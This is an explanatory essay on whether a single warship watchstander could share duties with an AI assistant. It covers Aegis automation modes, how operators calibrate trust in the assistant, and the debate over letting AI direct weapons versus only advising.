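# Sharing a Warship's Watch Between One Sailor and an AI: Trust, Weapons and Training

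## How a warship's watch works and where AI would enter it

A warship at sea runs around the clock, so its crew divides the day into watches, which are fixed periods of duty at one station, such as the helm, an engine control panel or a radar console. The sailor on duty is called the watchstander, and some watchstanders can fire missiles and guns. One proposal would pair a single sailor with an AI assistant, software that would monitor the sensors, sort what they detect and suggest or take action, so that one person could do work that now occupies several. Five US destroyers are already due to get a narrower kind of AI that detects vessels, as Naval Today reported in *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). An assistant that can direct weapons is a much harder case, because the sailor has to judge, sometimes within seconds, how far to rely on it.

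### The watch and the combat information center

Crews split into sections that relieve one another. With three sections and four-hour watches, a sailor has four hours on and eight off, though maintenance, drills and meals come out of the eight. With two sections, a sailor spends half of every day on watch. A station that must be staffed at all hours takes three qualified sailors in a three-section rotation, so software that made the station unnecessary would free three people. Cutting them from the crew would also leave three fewer people for general quarters, when everyone aboard has a battle station.

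Sailors direct the ship's weapons from the combat information center (CIC), a room of consoles and large displays that the Royal Navy calls the operations room. *Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy course for junior officers that predates much of today's equipment, lists five jobs for the CIC: gathering, processing, displaying and evaluating information, and passing it to whoever needs it. The course lists fourteen sources of that information, including radar, sonar, weather forecasts and voice radio.

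The tactical action officer (TAO) is the central figure in a fight and represents the captain in defending the ship and using its weapons. The captain designates each TAO in writing and usually grants them authority to release weapons. The TAO takes charge of the CIC during wartime steaming and at general quarters, while a more junior CIC watch officer runs it during peacetime steaming.

On ships with Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, an air-defense coordinator runs the air battle under the TAO, and an identification supervisor is responsible for how each aircraft is labeled. The operators around them include a tracking supervisor, who keeps the tactical picture accurate, and an electronic warfare supervisor, who watches for others' radar emissions and starts countermeasures. A weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the missile and gun teams, and an air intercept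 controller guides friendly fighters. Titles and numbers vary with the ship and its state of readiness. Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS *Ramage*, put the watch at "ten or twelve people" in an interview for Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which he considered a small number.

The work is tiring, and its long dull stretches can end without warning. The watch supervisor moves people between stations to limit boredom and fatigue. *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (Fox, Stephenson and colleagues) describes Aegis operators who must locate and monitor several hostile targets at once, a load that often strains attention and degrades performance. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe) presents a computer model of an Aegis air-defense team that includes fatigue and experience as well as the weather and the number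 of aircraft.

### One unknown aircraft, from detection to assessment

A kill chain is the series of steps that ends in the use of a weapon. Navies call it a chain because a break at any link stops the process. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), Johnson, Green and colleagues divided it into 28 functions to examine where AI might help with each. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which governs how combat-system manuals describe the process, groups the steps more broadly. Detection, tracking and identification come first, followed by threat evaluation and the pairing of threats with weapons, then engagement and assessment.

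An aircraft that appears 60 nautical miles from a destroyer and heads toward it at 450 knots will be overhead in eight minutes. If it carries missiles, it can fire them well before that.

The radar is the first to detect a contact. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the main Aegis radar detects and tracks targets automatically and can follow more than 100 of them. On older ships a sailor watched a scope and called out each contact, but an Aegis radar operator spends more of the watch adjusting the radar for weather, land echoes and jamming, and noticing when it performs badly. A learned model could take over some of that tuning. A 2017 post on the US Naval Institute's USNI Blog described a hypothetical system that a sailor could tell, in ordinary words, to optimize the radar for land clutter in one sector and give the likely identity of anything approaching from there.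 At the time, several operators had to coordinate to do that.

The combat system turns successive detections into a track, which gives an object's position, course, speed and altitude. On some ships, the Ship Self-Defense System combines data from individual radars, intercepted emissions and identification signals into one composite track, according to the Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. The tracking supervisor looks for the software's mistakes, such as two tracks on one aircraft or two aircraft whose tracks have swapped. An AI assistant could help by watching every track at once and pointing out one that has just started to descend. Navy STP, a Navy program for moving small-business research into service, lists a project to build such an agent for Aegis, using neural networks trained by trial and reward.

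So far nobody knows what the aircraft is. The ship sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, and a friendly military aircraft should answer with the right code. According to *Division Officer Training*, an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. The identification supervisor therefore also checks the aircraft's radar emissions, course, altitude and maneuvers, how close it is to a civil air route, and whether it answers radio calls. Software can already label a track that meets preset criteria. A learned model could compare the track with thousands of earlier ones and propose an aircraft type. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for AI to help with the same identification problem in missile defense.

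*Trustable AI* (Dorton and Harper, 2021) describes how a software label misled the watch on a US aircraft carrier off Virginia as it prepared to deploy. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft to the TAO, who nearly sent the ship to general quarters before working out that no such threat could be there. The software was set to classify every track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander did not know this, and the display showed no reason for the label. Afterward the TAO distrusted the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to regain that trust.

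Correctly identifying an aircraft does not establish its intent. A foreign fighter may be attacking, patrolling or just curious. In threat evaluation, the air-defense coordinator and the TAO weigh how soon the aircraft could do harm and whether it behaves like an attacker. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher studied how US Navy officers make this judgment and used their data to build a model and guidelines for a display to support it. The combat system can rank tracks by urgency, but the ranking does not keep innocent explanations in view. An assistant could remind the officers that the aircraft might be, for example, an airliner off its route, show them the evidence on each side, and suggest a radio call that would help settle the question.

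If the aircraft still looks hostile, somebody must match it to a weapon. The specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* provides for manual, semiautomatic and automatic pairing. A destroyer defends itself in layers, first with long-range missiles, then with shorter-range missiles, then with a rapid-fire gun. It also uses decoys and jamming. The coordinator has to consider the next attacker too, since a missile fired now can't be used later. Software could search many combinations and recommend a weapon, or a better-placed ship to fire it. That is part of the aim of the Integrated Combat System, a common software suite the US Navy wants across its fleet. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) reports plans for groups of ships whose systems would jointly choose a course of action, with decision aids to help people keep up.

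Next, the captain or the TAO checks that the rules of engagement allow the shot and gives the order, an operator presses the button, and the system launches the missile and guides it. An AI assistant could help only with the check, for instance by showing that nobody has yet warned the aircraft on the civilian frequency. It could also give the order, and most of the disagreement about AI on watch concerns that step. Johnson and colleagues list checking the rules and issuing the order as separate functions, and observe that functions with more decision risk often need a human user.

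Operators assess the result within seconds. They watch whether the missile meets the target and whether the track disappears, and judge whether there is time for a second shot or only for the gun. An assistant could estimate from the radar return whether the target is breaking up, and have the next engagement ready.

### From manual control to automatic fire

Aegis already lets a crew hand over much of this sequence. *Army of None* gives the fullest public account, drawn from Galluch and a simulator demonstration he arranged. The system has four settings for engagements. In the table, a firing solution is the calculation a weapon needs to hit a particular track.

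| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the tracks | Direct each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide whether to fire, and fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires on any track that meets the preset conditions | Nothing further, but can intervene to stop it |

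The usual terms for the person's position come from work such as *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). A person in the loop must approve each engagement before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act and can only stop it. When the person is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The name Auto SM is misleading because that mode still keeps a sailor in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the sailor on the loop.

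A crew chooses a setting for each kind of threat by writing preset engagement rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements. Aircraft might fall under Auto SM, while cruise missiles, which leave less warning, fall under Auto-Special. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the rules months before a deployment, based on the region and the weapons likely there, and the captain approves them. On arrival, the crew electrically cuts off the weapons and tests the rules against real local traffic to see whether anything in ordinary peacetime would trigger them. Only the captain, or a TAO to whom the captain has delegated that power in writing, may activate the rules. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with none active, but he kept a package of rules ready for saturation, when more threats arrive than the watch can handle one by one.

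In the simulator, Galluch's team took a manual shot in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special launched the missiles within a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the ship's most automatic setting, nothing could fire until the tactical action officer (TAO) turned a physical key from red to green. The TAO turned it back as soon as the missile was away. On the last run, Galluch ordered the team to abort a missile already in flight, and they destroyed it.

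How much control a human supervisor has depends on how fast they must react. Scharre says a supervisor who cannot react in time has only an illusion of control, like an inattentive driver in fast, dense traffic. He has also objected to treating Aegis as proof that unsupervised weapons are nothing new. In an interview for the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he said the true equivalent of an unsupervised weapon would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everyone get off.

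### Rules, learned models and language models

The term "AI" covers at least three kinds of software here, and a sailor would have to check each one differently.

A doctrine statement is a fixed rule. The real ones are secret, but a made-up example would recommend engaging any track that is below 200 feet, faster than 500 knots, closing on the ship and silent to IFF. Anyone on the ship's doctrine board can read the rule and argue about the 200-foot limit. They still may not foresee all its effects, because rules interact with one another and with conditions nobody thought to test. Scharre recalls eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The carrier incident off Virginia also came from a rule. The users described the software as AI, but the fault lay in a human-chosen setting that nobody had explained to the watchstander.

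A learned model has no such line to read, because what it learned from examples is stored in a great many numerical weights. It can pick up patterns that no officer could write down, which makes it appealing for identification, but it can also fail in ways that look bizarre to a person. The standard example, which Scharre cites, is a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling static as animals with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but a crew still cannot find such a model's limits by inspecting it. They have to test it, and the tests cover only the conditions someone thought of. The USNI Blog post suggested training on records from system trials, fleet exercises and missile tests, which presumably hold many more practice targets than real attackers.

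A language-model assistant uses the kind of program behind today's chatbots and works mainly through words. It could answer the TAO's question about why a track has changed color, summarize the last four hours for the oncoming watch, or turn a spoken order into console settings. It would probably work on top of the other two kinds, consulting a classifier and the doctrine statements and reporting the result in plain English. But its explanation of a label could be fluent without describing how the classifier reached it, and a tired sailor would have little means of telling.

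### What it means to trust such a system

Most of this research uses the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions are common in the CIC, where the sailor often can't simply check an answer and a wrong one matters.

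Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust an automated aid and have no time to switch it on, or may doubt a system and still rely on it when there are too many tracks to handle. Galluch's team relied on Auto-Special but trusted it very little, letting it fire while keeping a hand on the key throughout.

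A captain's practical concern is whether reliance on the AI is deserved. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Overtrust is relying on it more than that, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is relying on it less. Their examples come from outside combat. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (2026), raises the same concern for a destroyer's second-in-command, asking whether sailors will trust the AI enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking.

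The words "in the situation at hand" matter in that definition because the same software can deserve different levels of trust in different settings. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On a quiet patrol where one track in a thousand is hostile, a thousand tracks will produce about eleven alarms, of which about ten are false. In a battle where half the tracks are hostile, 99 alarms in 100 are real. A sailor who believed every alarm would be badly overtrusting the classifier on patrol but would be about right in the battle. A sailor who learned to dismiss alarms on patrol would have a habit that is dangerous in battle.

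Trust calibration also has to be specific. Lee and See distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its functions or modes. A watchstander may have good reason to trust the position radar gives for an aircraft but little reason to trust the label identifying it. Someone who has only a general level of trust in "the AI" cannot make that distinction, and an assistant that sounds equally confident in every answer will not help them make it.

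### Why a weapon is different from a maintenance log

If an AI assistant enters the wrong oil pressure in a pump's maintenance log, somebody may notice at the next inspection and correct it. At worst the pump fails, which can be serious, but the crew will have had days or weeks to catch the mistake. According to Scharre, the damage an automated system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs wrong before a person can correct it. Slow correction is tolerable for a log entry because the hazard is low, but a missile is extremely hazardous and its flight time is the most anyone has to correct a mistake.

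The pace makes this worse, because an anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters a second and first seen at 27 kilometers arrives in 90 seconds. Galluch's team needed well under a minute for a manual shot, but that was against a single simulated track in a demonstration, and those 90 seconds must also cover any time for doubt and the interceptor's flight. Holding fire is also risky, because a crew that waits for certainty may lose the ship, whereas a maintenance assistant that is unsure can leave the field blank and ask someone in the morning.

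Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy, contrary to a common belief, does not require a human in the loop. The captain is still responsible for the ship's weapons, including a missile launched under Auto-Special on rules approved months earlier. With a doctrine statement, the captain can read every condition before signing. If a learned model decides which tracks meet those conditions, nobody aboard can read in advance how it will behave, so the captain has to rely on tests and what the crew has seen it do.

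## The case for pairing each sailor with an AI and letting trust grow

People who favor pairing would base trust mainly on what the crew has seen the AI do, much as trust grows between two sailors who have shared a lot of watches. Roughly, they would give a watchstander an AI partner early and start the pair on work where a mistake would do little harm. The two would train and stand watches together, and the AI would do more as its record got longer.

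No single document appears to set out the whole scheme for a warship, and most of the people who proposed its parts did not have a destroyer's CIC in mind. Runde, Godin and Blais (2021) come closest in *Extending CA with AI COAs for Wargaming*, a Naval Postgraduate School study of how Marines coordinate artillery and air strikes. They describe a "cognitive assistant" that would act as the operator's peer and switch between three modes: monitoring, advising, and full autonomy within set limits. They watched a Marine exercise in California and reviewed the research, but the assistant was still a concept, and its benefits were a hypothesis.

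*A Flank Bell*, a 2021 U.S. Naval Institute blog post, calls for the Pentagon to begin building human-machine teams now, even on "simple administrative tasks." Barton and Chuprevich (2022), in *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*, warn that people and AI will not be compatible "out of the box." The two Marine majors diagrammed how an AI teammate might have changed what crews did in real disasters, including the US cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In one diagram, the AI takes over tasks when time runs short.

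However, their AI and the British version both serve a whole team. A UK government (2023) summary of the Intelligent Ship project uses one term for any mix of software agents and operators that has to reach a decision together. Pairing one sailor with one AI is the least developed part of the proposal. A short story on the website of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) takes the staff cuts furthest. On an aircraft carrier that the narrator calls a husk, the single remaining intelligence officer turns the AI's output into assessments for two commanders.

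### Too much data and too few people

The argument usually begins with the amount of data. According to Janes' *Trust in the machine*, modern sensors and data links deliver so much information that it threatens to overwhelm naval commanders and their teams. Uncrewed vessels add more, and Defense Daily reports that the US Fourth Fleet wants AI tools to help watchstanders sift it. Runde and colleagues point out that more information improves decisions only up to the limit of what a person can take in, and beyond that it adds to the load. A good assistant would therefore have to filter out much of this information, and the sailor would have to trust its choices without seeing what it left out.

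Pairing sailors with AI could also ease crew shortages. Suppose a ship has only four qualified sailors for two stations, so each stands twelve hours of watch a day. If one sailor with an AI could cover both stations, the same four people would stand six hours each. Workload studies are needed to determine whether one sailor could do both jobs.

Supporters also think people and machines fail in different ways, so each can catch the other's mistakes. Software can watch every track for hours without getting bored, while a person can judge whether an attack is plausible under the circumstances. Barton and Chuprevich retell an incident from October 1960, when an early-warning system in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The system had detected the rising moon, and its operators realized this in time. *A Flank Bell* gives a newer example, a simulated dogfight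 that an algorithm won while taking risks no human pilot would take. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the same reasoning at the Pentagon, which hopes pairing will limit the risks of unchecked autonomy and make use of human judgment.

An AI assistant can't help a sailor who switches it off. Military Officer Magazine's *Teaming Up With AI* describes a pilot who did this during air-combat tests at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He was convinced that the AI would make mistakes and endanger his mission, so he never found out whether it could help. His example is a reason to introduce sailors to an AI early, while they have time to learn what it does well.

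### How aviators come to trust a wingman

The fullest account of how such trust might grow is a 2021 article on naval aviation in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. It starts from a test the Navy announced that June, in which an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25A Stingray, refueled a piloted fighter in flight. Later uncrewed aircraft might serve as wingmen, which fly alongside a lead pilot and provide support in a fight, and the pilot would need some reason to trust them.

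Pilots already trust other aviators and their own aircraft. Trust in other aviators begins in flight school, where students spend hundreds of hours in classes, simulators and the air. Their gold wings show that they reached a known standard, so a pilot can fly with someone they met that morning. Trust in the aircraft comes from built-in tests, checks before every flight and long experience with the type. It also depends on the plane captain, who prepares the aircraft and signs for those checks.

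The article proposes putting AI through the same steps. An AI would qualify only for a particular aircraft and mission, just as an F/A-18 pilot is not qualified to fly a P-8 patrol plane. Aviators would start training with it early, and a human specialist would sign off on its software before a flight. After enough flights the novelty would wear off. The Stingray made headlines when it first refueled a fighter, but such refuelings will be routine by the hundredth.

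The article divides trust in an AI into three dimensions, all of which apply to a ship's watch. One is performance, which means that the system does what its users intend, consistently and fast enough, and can handle data unlike any it has processed before. In the combat information center, a classifier should label the same aircraft the same way each time, and early enough for the sailor to respond.

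Operations covers certification, the security of networks and data, and what the article calls AI "humility," which lets the pilot know which conditions may strain the AI's decision-making. The article says the pilot should also understand how the AI will respond to that uncertainty. A shipboard assistant might warn that its labels are poor near a coastline and leave a doubtful track marked unknown. The software on the carrier off Virginia always responded to uncertainty by assuming the worst, but the watchstander didn't know that. Dorton and Harper interviewed a signals collector who knew their AI tool was good at pointing out things a person might miss but bad at identifying them. The collector used it only to point things out and was happy with it.

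Ethics means that the AI carries out missions to the same standards as the aviator, and that people can see how and why it makes its decisions. Performance is fairly easy to test, but it is hard to say how to test ethics, beyond running the AI through many simulated cases and checking that it obeys the rules of engagement. The article also counts privacy as part of ethics. Developers might store a pilot's conversations with the AI to train the next version, and contractors or foreign partners might have access to them. A watchstander could talk to an assistant for eight hours a day, and might stop admitting to doubts if they expected strangers to listen.

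### Support from the Navy's leadership

Posey's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* (2025) makes a similar case for maritime operations centers, the headquarters from which the US Navy directs its fleets. Posey, a Navy commander who teaches at the Army War College, wants AI to relieve watchstanders there of burdensome work so that they can pass the fleet commander only what matters most. He thinks it could help detect threats and choose targets, "but only if operators trust its outputs." He thinks that trust requires transparency, reliability and thorough training. He wants watchstanders to arrive already knowing that AI can be biased, fail in an unfamiliar context or misread a situation.

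He also asks the Navy to standardize how its commands collect data. Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the director of naval intelligence, said in Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025) that the data source "has to be trusted and curated." Bad data could mislead even a sailor who knows well how an assistant behaves.

A fleet headquarters staff usually has longer to decide than a destroyer's crew facing an incoming missile. Posey's argument therefore carries over better to the quiet hours of a ship's watch than to the last ninety seconds of an attack.

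Posey addressed his essay to the new Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's highest-ranking officer. In February 2026, Caudle unveiled his Fighting Instructions, a framework for how the Navy organizes and fights, in a speech covered by the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy’s “Fighting Instructions”* (2026). The instructions call for building AI into core naval functions and for data standards across the fleet, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy CNO is ‘all ahead flank’ on AI*. These goals are much more general than pairing each watchstander with an AI assistant.

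Caudle was more specific in conversation, describing an operations specialist trying to pick out an incoming missile among thousands of contacts, with algorithms recommending anything from a directed-energy weapon to a long-range missile. But he expects AI to improve the speed and quality of decisions at sea "more than actually reducing the workforce," and thinks it is more likely to cut jobs ashore. He seems to want AI to help sailors on watch without reducing their number. "We're not there yet," he said of the Navy's progress with AI. *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026) describes one of the surface force's current trials, a modest one in which an AI "sidekick" helps sailors maintain the SPY radar, the main radar on Aegis ships.

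### One watch, as an illustration

The following example and its numbers are invented. A destroyer is in a busy strait. On the 0400 to 0800 watch, one sailor and an AI assistant do the work of both the tracking supervisor and the identification supervisor. The TAO is in the room and keeps the authority to fire.

At 0345 the off-going sailor gives the usual brief, and the assistant adds a list of its labels that the sailor overruled. The new sailor then tests the assistant on a few recorded tracks with known answers. It labels them correctly but warns that rain to the northeast is making its labels there less reliable. The sailor also checks which functions would stop if the satellite link dropped, which Babick thinks any destroyer's second-in-command should ask.

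For the next two hours the assistant stays in monitoring mode, following 140 tracks and labeling the airliners whose transponder codes match a scheduled flight. The sailor checks ten labels an hour by hand, partly to stay alert. At 0520 they find that two tracks belong to the same helicopter, merge the tracks and log the error.

At 0610 an aircraft appears 55 nautical miles away, heading for the ship at 300 knots and not replying to IFF. It will be overhead in eleven minutes. The assistant switches to advising. It ranks a small cargo plane as the most likely explanation and a patrol aircraft second, but leaves the track marked unknown because it has few examples of either this far from an air route. It suggests a radio call. The sailor remembers that during the brief, the off-going sailor mentioned a cargo pilot who had complained about a broken transponder, a detail that never went into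 any database. The sailor tells the TAO that the track is unknown but probably civilian, explains why, and makes the call. The pilot answers at 0614.

At 0702 a missile appears low over the water, 24 kilometers out and moving at 300 meters a second, so it will hit in 80 seconds. The assistant recommends an interceptor. The sailor has a few seconds to judge whether the track is real and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way, and then the TAO gives the order. The interceptor launches 30 seconds after the missile appeared, with the missile still 15 kilometers away and time for a second shot. The TAO has sounded general quarters, but the rest of the crew needs minutes to reach their stations, so the small watch faces the first missile without them.

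Supporters of pairing disagree about who should decide at that moment. In *A Flank Bell*, the human always makes the final call, but the third mode that Runde and colleagues describe would let an assistant act by itself within limits.

The interceptor hits. Everyone stays at general quarters until 0850, when the sailor goes over the log with their relief. The log includes the doubled helicopter track, the cargo plane and one correct recommendation against one missile.

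### Where an AI differs from a wingman

A human wingman has a reason to be careful, because misjudging an approaching fighter could kill them too, and the lead pilot knows this. The AI would be lost with the destroyer, but that gives it no such reason. Supporters can answer that pilots also trust their aircraft, which cannot fear crashing. That trust is reasonable for an engine, but no pilot relies on an engine to decide who is friendly, and an AI partner would make that kind of judgment all day.

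Pilots can also question each other after a flight. When the lead asks why the wingman turned left, even a bad answer is informative. An assistant's explanation may not match what the classifier did, so the crew would do better to work from the recorded data. They could rerun the 0610 contact with a lower altitude or a working transponder to see when the label changes, and repeat the test a thousand times. But someone aboard would need the time and skill to do this.

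Repetition is a bigger problem for the analogy. Suppose a tanker drone fails in 1 percent of refuelings, independently each time. It has better than a one-in-three chance of completing its first hundred without a failure, so a clean record of that length proves less than it seems to. On watch, the pair will label thousands of airliners, and the sailor will learn how well the AI does that. But they may finish a deployment without seeing a real attack, so the sailor will know least about how the AI performs when a mistake would be worst.

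Navies already let a tactical action officer (TAO) qualify on exercises and simulators without ever having fought. That precedent is weaker support for trusting an AI, because captains have spent their lives learning how people carry skills from practice into real events and have no comparable experience with learned models.

An update can also change an AI partner overnight, more abruptly than a human partner would change. The U.S. Naval Institute article provides for specialists to approve each new version, but their approval would not tell a sailor which habits learned with the old version are still safe. If every destroyer runs the same version, all of them have the same blind spots, which an enemy could look for. An article in Proceedings (2022) warns that machine learning is especially vulnerable to deception, and that human-machine teaming, the usual remedy, is itself "unexpectedly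 fragile."

Trust may also keep growing after it should have stopped. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, describes how people who supervise a constrained autonomous system can slip into passive monitoring, and at higher levels of autonomy defer to the system because it seems reliable. A sailor who checks ten of the assistant's labels an hour in the first month may check only two an hour by the sixth because the assistant has a good record.

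Supporters would say they want a partner the sailor can argue with. *Trust in AI*, from the British defense institute RUSI, says commanders must understand artificial teammates well enough to challenge them as well as work with them. In the invented watch, the sailor had four minutes to challenge the AI about the cargo plane, but only a few seconds about the missile. The proposal is easiest to defend if the AI is trusted with each job separately, based on its record at that job. After several thousand checked cases, a captain might let it label airliners unprompted. That record would not justify letting it fire a missile, and it is hard to see how the AI could build a comparable combat record on a ship at peace.

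## The case for an AI that advises but does not direct weapons

A captain can let AI do a lot on watch and still refuse to let it direct weapons. The software may sort tracks, summarize logs and even recommend a missile, but a person decides whether to launch it. Some people support this limit because they doubt the software will work in a fight. Others think a machine can never be held responsible for a death, however well it works.

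### What Babick would hand over and what he would keep

Babick, a retired naval officer, wants shipboard AI to be "bounded, transparent, and resilient" and to run on the ship's own hardware. A destroyer can lose its satellite link to jamming or a broken antenna, and in a fight its crew may choose to stop transmitting because an enemy can use the signals to locate the ship. Babick works for EdgeRunner and has a background in AI that runs on local hardware, so he may have a commercial interest in this requirement, but it is hard to dispute for anything a crew would need in battle.

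He would give the AI four main jobs, each with a limit.

| Job | What the AI would do | What Babick withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Find recurring faults in the ship's own records and recommend repairs | The engineers' judgment; the AI must show its evidence and its confidence |
| Logs and reports | Summarize them and connect problems in different departments | Any conclusion that hides its sources |
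| Emergencies | Find the approved instructions for a fire or flood | Writing new procedures |
| Training | Write practice scenarios and track progress toward qualification | Mentoring and direct observation by experienced sailors |

None of these jobs involves a weapon, though Babick also expects AI to assist in every aspect of naval warfare. His view of command implies that an AI may not fire, although he never says so outright. He holds that final authority must always rest with the accountable officers, and that an officer who accepts a machine's recommendation is responsible for the whole result. If the AI chose a target and fired, an officer would have to answer for a decision that no officer had made.

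Someone could accept that accountability requires an officer to decide something but still resist the conclusion, because this requirement doesn't settle whether the officer must decide at the moment of firing or could do so months earlier. A captain who approves preset engagement rules for Aegis, for example, is already answerable for whatever those rules do.

Babick also worries that sailors will lose the ability to work without the AI, as he says they lost much of their skill at navigating by the stars once they had GPS. He wants the AI to improve a crew's performance when it works, and the crew to be able to do the job without it when it fails. Before accepting a tool, the ship's second-in-command should ask what manual process exists if it fails, whether the watch has trained without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or now relies on the software for it.

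That standard is hard to reconcile with a smaller watch. If one sailor and an AI cover two stations and the AI fails during an attack, somebody has to take the second station. The ship must either carry an extra person or have a sailor who can do both jobs unaided, and with such a sailor it would hardly need the AI to cut a position. Under Babick's version, the ship therefore loses most of the crew reduction that makes pairing attractive.

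Supporters of pairing could answer that Aegis fails the same test. No crew could track a saturation attack by hand, and navies have accepted their dependence on the system and bought spares and backups. That answer is fair for a system with a long record of failures that the crew knows how to repair, but weaker for a learned model that can go wrong without any sign of a fault. Babick's example is a maintenance model trained on peacetime steaming, which could give dangerous advice when the crew drives the engines much harder in combat.

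Babick's remedy is to train watchstanders to ask what data each recommendation came from, how confident the model is and what it left out. These are good questions, but he also describes crews standing six hours on and six hours off for weeks. A sailor in the fourth week of that schedule could easily ask them much less often.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Supporters of pairing often call the AI a teammate, and DSIAC's *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams*, from a US defense research center, describes a shift from treating machines as tools to treating them as peers. Critics think the word is wrong and, on a watch, dangerous. Sailors expect a teammate to understand why the ship is there and to speak up when something looks odd. If they expect the same of software, they may stop looking for anything odd themselves.

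In *Human Machine Interactions as Partnership*, a set of slides from the Naval Postgraduate School, Gallup and Nissen compare human-machine teaming to a driver "teaming" with a car by switching on cruise control. Cruise control holds a speed very well but has no information about the driver's destination.

Gallup and Nissen draw on cybernetics, the study of control systems, to argue against letting a machine release weapons. They rely on Ross Ashby's idea of "requisite variety": a controller can keep a system within acceptable limits only if it has enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong. A thermostat needs very few responses, but in war the acceptable limits themselves change with the commander's intent, the weapons left, the willingness to take casualties and the effect on the wider conflict. An aircraft might call for a radio warning one day and a missile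 the next because a war started overnight, even if the radar picture is identical. Gallup and Nissen conclude that current systems lack the variety needed for weapons release authority, and that training them on more examples won't supply it.

The argument is strong when a decision needs a lot of context, as with a silent aircraft near an air route. It is much weaker once war has started and a missile is 20 kilometers away, because few sensible responses remain and the captain can supply the context in advance by choosing when to activate the preset rules. A tired officer can also handle only a limited range of situations.

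A 2019 article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposes dropping the word "intelligence" as well, in favor of duller names such as "automatic pattern recognizers," to remind operators that the software is fallible. It cites an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person could see the change, yet a leading image classifier relabeled it a gibbon. An enemy could try the same thing on software that separates friend from foe.

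The article also examines the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. The car's software was uncertain what was ahead for up to six seconds, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that hard braking was needed. Its designers had not given it the job of emergency braking or any way to alert the human supervisor. On a ship, the division of work between sailor and software therefore has to be explicit, including who acts when the software is unsure.

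The article models the AI's role on the under-instruction watchstander, a trainee who stands watch beside a qualified sailor. It also proposes fixed limits that a person can inspect. For example, a weapon might stay unarmed until the system had a set number of signs of a threat, one of which could be a human's identification of the target.

The trainee comparison is awkward for this side because trainees who do well eventually stand watch alone, which is roughly what supporters of growing trust want for the AI. The article's answer is that software cannot explain itself or face a court-martial, an objection that doesn't depend on how good the software is. The article could also argue in 2019 that no autonomous system had anything like the breadth of human decision-making, but AI has improved so much since then that this argument is now weak.

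The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a similar case about design. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, he thinks that describing AI as a teammate leads designers to imitate human companionship and blurs who is responsible, while describing it as a powerful tool leads them to aim for control and predictable results.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a human-AI team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted the experiments in 53 papers and found that in the largest group, 18 studies, one AI made a recommendation and one person decided. It also found that the usual definitions do not clearly distinguish a teammate from a tool. Much of the research that supporters cite for "teaming" may therefore be research on advisers, and success with an adviser is weak evidence for letting a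 machine act.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) makes the best argument against calling the AI a tool. An opaque AI can surprise its user in a way a hammer doesn't, and Wood thinks treating the two alike is risky, perhaps negligent. He prefers to compare the sailor to a military dog handler. Handlers would work with the AI while developers were still training it, try to trick it, and learn when it is likely to misbehave. They would also be responsible for the decision to let it act.

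Wood thinks this kind of familiarity matters more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their animal more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist understands much better why it behaves as it does. If he is right, Babick's demand for visible reasoning is partly misplaced, because a sailor needs time using the system more than explanations from it. Wood allows that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system, but they can also dull the handler's instincts.

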